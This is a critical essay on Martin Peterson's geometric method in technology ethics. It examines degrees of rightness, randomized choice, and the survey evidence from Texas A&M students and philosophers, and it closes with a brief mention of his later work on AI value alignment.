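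Andrić and Tanyi (2016), in *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness*, argue against the inference from clashing aspects to degrees of rightness. Peterson rejects what he calls the binary theory, the view that every act with any moral status is either right or wrong. But a binary theorist can accept that there are reasons on both sides. Ross, for example, thought that several duties can bear on an act, but that the act is simply right if it is fitting in light of all of them.

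*Ethics in the Gray Area* keeps some of the geometry, but the regions in its third chapter belong to sources of normativity, such as morality and self-interest. The chapter is a revised version of an essay from about the time of the technology book. In a review of Peterson's book, the philosopher Aleksander Domosławski gives saving a child without any sacrifice to oneself as a prototype in which only morality is relevant. When the sources conflict, people compare the case with such prototypes, and a gray area arises because each source has several. The chapter still includes a Voronoi diagram with five seed points, but the book's argument from conflicting reasons doesn't use one. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a young man must choose between joining the French resistance and looking after his mother. Peterson holds that there are reasons for each option which the opposing reasons neither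 weaken nor cancel, so neither option is entirely right.

Peterson also makes the rule about randomizing more exact. An act that is neither entirely right nor entirely wrong is rationally permissible only if the agent chooses it at random, with a probability that reflects its degree of rightness. An agent with two options that are right to degrees 0.6 and 0.4 should choose the first with probability 0.6.

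Domosławski compares this with betting on a die. One bet wins a dollar on 5 or 6, the other on 1 to 4. Someone who chooses each bet in proportion to its expected value picks the first a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time, and expects to win 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9 of a dollar. She would expect 2/3 of a dollar if she always picked the second. The comparison is not quite fair, because the worse bet has no advantage of its own, whereas the less right act may meet a principle that the other violates. His example of a drowning child is harder to answer. Suppose saving the child is right only to degree 0.99 because it involves using someone as a means. An agent who follows Peterson's rule will then let the child drown one time in a hundred. Using someone as a means makes the rescue slightly worse, but it is hard to see why it should ever make letting the child drown permissible.

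Peterson defends randomizing by arguing that simply choosing the act with the highest degree of rightness goes wrong in sequences of choices. For example, saving a child by using two people as means might be right to degree 0.98, and using only one right to degree 0.99, but the first option might put the agent in a position to save more children later. Domosławski replies that the later rescues should already raise the first option's degree. That seems correct, so the example gives randomizing little support.

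In *Dutilitarianism* (2025), Peterson argues for degrees of rightness in another way. Dutilitarianism is the view that both consequences and duties make acts right or wrong. *How to make progress in moral theory?* (Seidel 2026) sets out his argument. Peterson adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, putting moral theories in place of voters. If a hybrid theory ranks all acts completely and consistently and satisfies two further conditions, one of the theories it combines will determine its ranking. To keep a real compromise between the theories, Peterson gives up complete rankings. This creates a gray area, and he argues that acts in it are a bit right and a bit wrong.

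Seidel objects that even if the hybrid always gives the same verdicts as utilitarianism, it may do so for different reasons. For example, when keeping a promise is right on both theories, it may be right on the hybrid because it was promised. Peterson answered his critics in *The dutilitarian compromise and degrees of rightness* (2026). The argument Seidel describes ranks acts and doesn't use distances between cases. Gradualism therefore doesn't depend on the geometric method, but the geometric method still needs gradualism, or something else, to handle its gray areas.

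### Weighing under other names

Peterson adopted the rule of one principle per case because he found talk of weighing and balancing obscure. The vague words that Shrader-Frechette complains about make it doubtful that he has avoided weighing or balancing. She asks how a principle can settle a case when people can still read it in contradictory ways.

Whether the principles clash also depends on what "reasonable" means. If a precaution is reasonable only when it isn't too expensive, the government with the reactors may find that stronger containment buildings are enough and closure is excessive. Running the upgraded reactors might then meet both principles. If cost is irrelevant to what is reasonable, the clash remains. Anyone who adopts the first reading has to decide how much money a given reduction in danger is worth, but giving the cost-benefit principle no weight was supposed to exclude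 that comparison.

Shea finds that weighing "returned under a variety of new guises". One is the set of filters that Peterson uses to keep the cost-benefit principle within moral constraints. He changes the description of the case or removes options before the calculation, rather than assigning a number to a violated right. But someone must decide which violations are serious enough to remove an option that would benefit thousands of people. Another guise is the fairness principle, in which the meaning of "fair" depends on where a case lies in moral space. Shea also counts disagreements about which paradigm case is most similar as a form of weighing.

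Verheyen and Peterson concede the last point in their discussion of Ross. They say that overlapping regions give their principles some of the flexibility of his duties, but that their account does not capture the balancing itself, because similarity judgments "describe the situation after the balancing process". Someone who rates the solvent case as close to the *Challenger* launch may already have decided that the danger matters more than the cost of a ban. The distances 1.8 and 2.2 would then record her decision without explaining it. In the Swedish article, Peterson had presented the geometry as a rigorous way to balance conflicting principles. After the concession, he can claim only that it makes the results of people's balancing explicit, so that others can check whether they treat similar cases alike. Two doctors who disagree about the blood transfusion would probably place the case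 differently on the map, and they would still need a reason to prefer one placement.

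## What surveys of students and philosophers found

In his Swedish article, Peterson mentions three surveys he has run to find out how people compare cases: one of 583 students at Texas A&M University, one of 240 philosophers, and a third that he doesn't describe.

The students rated pairs of cases for similarity and chose one of the five principles for each of ten cases. For the *Challenger* launch, 89.5 per cent chose the precautionary principle. Peterson considers this about as close to unanimity as a survey of students can get, since students don't always read the questions before answering. The students disagreed considerably more about non-paradigmatic cases. For each pair, the similarity ratings had a standard deviation of a little over 1, which Peterson takes as fairly strong agreement. But the averages in his table run only from 0.9 to 4.8, so students could easily have disagreed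 about which of two cases was closer to a third.

Peterson then checked whether the students' choices of principle matched the map. He located each principle's paradigm case ex post, by averaging the positions of the cases to which most students applied that principle. Eight of the ten cases fell in the region of the principle most students had applied to them. Most students applied the precautionary principle to the other two, but one lay in the sustainability region and the other in the fairness region.

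This is weaker support than eight out of ten suggests. On Peterson's map, sustainability and fairness have only one case each, so the "average" is the case itself, and the case can't fall in the wrong region. Two of the four precautionary cases did fall in the wrong region. The remaining cases also helped determine the averages that Peterson compared them with. A stricter test would leave a case out of the average and then check which region it falls in.

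The philosophers gave nearly the same similarity ratings as the students, and Peterson infers that the results are not arbitrary. But people can agree about similarity and still choose different principles. In his review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Shea notes that only 41 per cent of the philosophers applied the sustainability principle to a case about climate change, which Peterson treats as an ex ante paradigm case for that principle. Peterson suggests that this may be partly because many of them were American, and Americans are generally sceptical of climate change. Shea thinks such scepticism is unlikely to have shaped the judgments of professional philosophers. A simpler explanation is that climate change also raises questions of precaution, cost and fairness, which would make it a poor paradigm case.

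Peterson also interprets the dimensions of his maps, roughly, as freedom, uncertainty and time. Shea finds this plausible but wants more argument for it, because the dimensions matter so much for understanding how the principles relate. One could test the interpretation by asking other people how much freedom or uncertainty is at stake in each case and checking whether their answers match where the cases fall on the axes.

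### The 2020 survey

Verheyen and Peterson designed a new survey to answer the critics. They recruited students from a mandatory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M for partial course credit, and 475 completed the survey. Each student chose one of the five principles, or none, for each of ten cases, and rated all 45 pairs of cases from "very dissimilar" to "very similar". The students in the book's study had each rated only a few pairs. The 219 students who took Survey A chose principles first, while the 256 who took Survey B rated similarity first, before seeing the principles.

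The researchers removed 83 students who failed an attention check, did not understand the instructions or admitted they had not made enough effort. This left 392 students, 173 in Survey A and 219 in Survey B. The median student took 26 minutes, which is less than half a minute per answer, including the time to read the cases.

Verheyen and Peterson wrote or selected two cases for each principle and tried to avoid superficial similarities within each pair. The table gives the percentage of students who chose the intended principle, along with the most common other answer.

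| Case | Intended principle | Chose it, A / B (%) | Most common other answer, A / B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety improvements | Cost-benefit | 58 / 68 | Precautionary, 27 / 22 |
| Cost of CO₂ emissions | Cost-benefit | 46 / 55 | Sustainability, 33 / 27 |
| *Challenger* launch | Precautionary | 86 / 82 | None of the five, 6 / 11 |
| Possibly carcinogenic solvent | Precautionary | 86 / 79 | Sustainability, 6 / 7 |
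| Water reservoir in Florida | Sustainability | 75 / 76 | Cost-benefit, 13 / 10 |
| Biofuels | Sustainability | 73 / 76 | Cost-benefit, 15 / 14 |
| Internet censorship in China | Autonomy | 83 / 81 | Fairness, 10 / 11 |
| Fracking in Denton, Texas | Autonomy | 69 / 78 | Sustainability, 12 / fairness, 10 |
| Rural broadband | Fairness | 65 / 66 | Cost-benefit, 19 / 14 |
| SpaceX launchpad | Fairness | 62 / 59 | Autonomy, 17 / 23 |

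The intended principle was the most common choice for every case in both surveys, but only 9 per cent of students chose it for all ten cases. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.44 in Survey A and 0.47 in Survey B.

When the researchers averaged the similarity ratings and mapped them, the two cases for each principle lay close together. The maps from the two surveys looked alike, so choosing principles first had no apparent effect on how students compared the cases. Verheyen and Peterson conclude that people can discern the five principles even if they have never encountered them before. Given the order of the questions, the survey itself could not have prompted the students, but students in an engineering ethics course may have met such principles in class.

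The maps also passed two statistical tests. The first required their stress to be more than three standard deviations below the average for random maps, which meant below 0.174 in two dimensions and 0.092 in three. Survey A's maps met this threshold, and so did Survey B's, at 0.167 and 0.088, though the three-dimensional maps only just passed. For the second, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the actual ratings among the pairs of cases and mapped the result. Shuffled ratings rarely produced a map that fitted as well as the real one (*p* < 0.001 in each case). The students' average ratings therefore contain a pattern that depends on which cases they were comparing.

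### Stable averages and divided individuals

Shrader-Frechette objected to averaging the answers of people who may have different notions of similarity. Verheyen and Peterson reply that the averages are highly reliable. They split the students into halves, correlated the halves' average ratings and estimated a reliability of 0.99 for the full group in each survey. However, the average correlation between two individual students' ratings was only 0.29 in Survey A and 0.23 in Survey B.

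These figures are compatible because averaging many weakly related answers produces a stable result. If individuals correlate at *r* on average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected reliability of an average over *k* of them:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.29, this gives 0.99 for 173 students, 0.97 for half of them and 0.87 for 17. Verheyen and Peterson found 0.99, 0.97 and 0.88. The 0.97 for half the students is what one should expect from any group of that size whose members agree this weakly, but they take it to show that the reliability is not simply an effect of having many participants.

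High reliability means that another group of similar students would probably produce nearly the same averages, but this can happen even if the students don't share a notion of similarity. For example, they could fall into four equal groups, each with its own notion, so that ratings agree perfectly within a group and are uncorrelated between groups. Two students picked at random would then belong to the same group about a quarter of the time, so the average correlation would be about 0.25. By the formula, the average over 200 students would still have a reliability of 0.985. Such a sharp split is unlikely, since the intended pairs of cases would probably not have clustered so neatly, but a milder one is compatible with the reliability figures.

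A better reply comes from individual differences scaling, which starts from a common map and stretches or shrinks each axis by a weight fitted to each person's ratings. One student can then care more about danger, say, and another about freedom, while both use the same dimensions. A weight near zero would have meant that an axis had no bearing on a student's ratings. The researchers found no such weights, though they had to leave out one student who gave every pair the same rating. The result suggests that the students had something in common, although they gave it different emphasis.

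Students whose ratings fitted the common map poorly also tended to choose unintended principles, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. Verheyen and Peterson suggest that people who think other principles apply also see the similarities differently. Careless answers could produce the same correlation, because students who click at random will do badly on both tasks. Asking students to rate some pairs twice would help separate carelessness from moral disagreement.

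On balance, the survey shows that averaged judgments of moral similarity are not just noise. But the low correlations between individuals give some support to Shrader-Frechette's suspicion that people have different things in mind.

### What the maps leave open

The structure in the full maps of the averages seems to come mainly from the closeness of the two cases for the same principle, and these maps represent small dissimilarities better than large ones. Verheyen and Peterson mapped all 2⁵ = 32 sets of five cases that include one case for each principle. The large majority of these maps failed the shuffling test in both surveys. They reached a similar conclusion with 204 other students who had rated only five cases.

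The failures in three dimensions are less damaging than they look. Interval scaling lets the program add a constant to every dissimilarity, which makes it possible to fit any five cases in three dimensions with zero stress. Shuffling the ratings then can't make the fit worse, so the test can't distinguish the real ratings from shuffled ones. Most of the maps also failed in two dimensions, where this explanation doesn't apply.

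The weakness matters because the method needs more than pairs of similar cases. To decide whether a new case falls under the precautionary or the cost-benefit principle, one has to know where the boundary between them is, which depends on how far apart their paradigm cases are. The survey gives good evidence that students consider the solvent and the *Challenger* launch alike, but much weaker evidence about how far either is from the choice between car safety features.

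Small groups produce unreliable maps even with all ten cases. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of students and counted how many of the resulting maps failed at least one of the two tests:

| Students in sample | Two dimensions, A / B (%) | Three dimensions, A / B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 / 30 | 50 / 37 |
| 40 | 19 / 14 | 28 / 9 |
| 80 | 6 / 3 | 14 / 1 |

An ethics committee with a dozen members therefore shouldn't put much trust in a map of its own average ratings. It could still compare a new case with each paradigm case directly and discuss the differences.

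### Descriptions that suggest the answer

In her review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Shrader-Frechette argues that Peterson's short case descriptions determine which principle people will choose. The book's description of the German decision to phase out nuclear power mentions the meltdowns at Fukushima but not the legal limits on the industry's liability for accidents. By her figures, these limits would leave the public with more than 99 per cent of the losses from an accident like Chernobyl. If the description had included them, more people might have chosen the fairness principle. Similarly, the climate case quotes a report on rising emissions but omits that poor countries have emitted least and will suffer most.

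She is right that a description can steer the answer, and the 2020 survey contains a clear example. The Denton case is about a Texas law that took away cities' power to regulate fracking. Its description ends with the question of whether it was right to restrict the "independence, self-governance and freedom" of property owners, and the autonomy principle uses the same terms. Verheyen and Peterson showed students the principles' definitions along with the question of which one to apply, so a student could find the intended answer by matching the words.

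But the wording of the cases did not by itself determine the answers. Fewer students chose autonomy for Denton than for Chinese censorship, although the question about censorship repeats only the word "freedom" from the autonomy principle. The CO₂ case asks whether to spend tax money on reducing emissions if the cost significantly exceeds the value of the damage prevented. This almost states the cost-benefit principle, yet fewer than half of the students in Survey A chose it. In the climate case, 41 per cent of the philosophers chose sustainability, so a description with little detail need not produce a majority either.

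Peterson can defend thin descriptions of paradigm cases, since a paradigm case is supposed to make one principle stand out. But Verheyen and Peterson intended all ten of their cases as paradigm cases, so their survey shows that students can often tell which principle a case was written to illustrate. It doesn't test whether people apply the nearest paradigm case's principle to a difficult case, which is what the method is for. Testing that would require fuller descriptions of cases not written to illustrate a particular principle.

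### Why five principles?

The same feature of the design limits how much the survey can add to the dispute over the number of principles. Lokhorst objects that if five principles can divide moral space into regions, so can four or six. He asks why Peterson leaves out, for example, the maximin principle, which recommends the option whose worst possible outcome is best. He also asks why Peterson doesn't find out which principles matter by using factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few underlying variables behind many measurements. To Lokhorst, the five look like a list of fashionable topics in engineering ethics.

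Peterson can reply that the list is open to revision, but that is hard to reconcile with his claim that the five principles are necessary and jointly sufficient. In the 2020 survey, students chose "none of the principles listed here" only 3 to 4 per cent of the time. This is little evidence of sufficiency, because the researchers had selected every case to fit one of the five. Shrader-Frechette complains that Peterson neglects informed consent, and a survey with two cases about consent might well have produced a sixth cluster.

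The survey raises doubt about whether all five principles are necessary. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases overlap, and only a third dimension separates them. Students also often applied one of these principles to cases intended for the other, as nearly a quarter of respondents in Survey B did with the SpaceX launchpad. Verheyen and Peterson accept that someone could take this as a reason to prefer four principles. They add that it may be hard to formulate a single principle that captures intuitions about both autonomy and fairness without including the values behind the other three principles.

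A map of the cases could not determine the number of principles anyway, because two cases can lie close together and still call for different principles. Verheyen and Peterson leave open how large a difference between cases must be to justify a separate principle. The number affects the verdicts, although Lokhorst thinks little depends on it because the geometric construction works with any number. For example, if a paradigm case for a consent principle were added, that principle would apply to every case that lies closer to the new paradigm case than to the existing ones.

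### From averages to guidance

Even a perfectly stable map would only describe what people think. Verheyen and Peterson accept this, but they suggest two indirect uses for the results.

Similarity ratings can be used to check whether people are coherent. If the official from the solvent example rates her case as almost identical to the *Challenger* launch but applies the precautionary principle only to the launch, she isn't treating like cases alike. This check doesn't assume that her ratings are correct, and it requires only her own ratings, not a survey. Survey averages can show whether a group's typical answers fit together, but the typical answers may fit together even when many members' answers don't.

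The other use is guidance, which also requires people's similarity judgments to be reasonably accurate on average. Averaging helps when some people overestimate and others underestimate. If the correct distance between two cases is 3 and two people answer 2 and 4, the average is right. If they answer 4 and 5, the average is 4.5, and adding more people with the same bias won't correct it. The class from which Verheyen and Peterson recruited was 78 per cent male, and 88 per cent of its members were between 18 and 25, so the students may well share biases. The philosophers' similar ratings offer some reassurance, but Peterson attributes their answers about climate change to American scepticism, which assumes that many of them share a bias.

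Shrader-Frechette finds the book inconsistent on this point. Peterson writes that most people probably get more of the comparisons approximately right most of the time, but he declines to decide whether majority opinion is a good approximation of the correct moral opinion. The two statements are not strictly contradictory, since most people could be roughly right about similarity and still choose the wrong principle. But anyone who wants to act on the averages has to defend the premise that majority opinion is a good approximation, and the survey results can't support it because they include no independent measure of how similar two cases really are.

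In *The Ethics of Technology*, Peterson suggests making moral decisions from large numbers of comparisons by "delegating this task to machines", a passage Shrader-Frechette quotes. In 2019 he applied the idea to building autonomous systems whose values agree with human values. He proposed representing moral principles in such systems as regions of similar cases. He considered it an advantage that engineers would not have to specify in advance a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Shea doubts that the principles are yet suited to algorithmic use. Peterson has since published *How to measure value alignment in AI* (2024) with Gärdenfors and, alone, *Aligning Technology with Human Values* (2025), which is about what its subtitle calls "the measurement problem".
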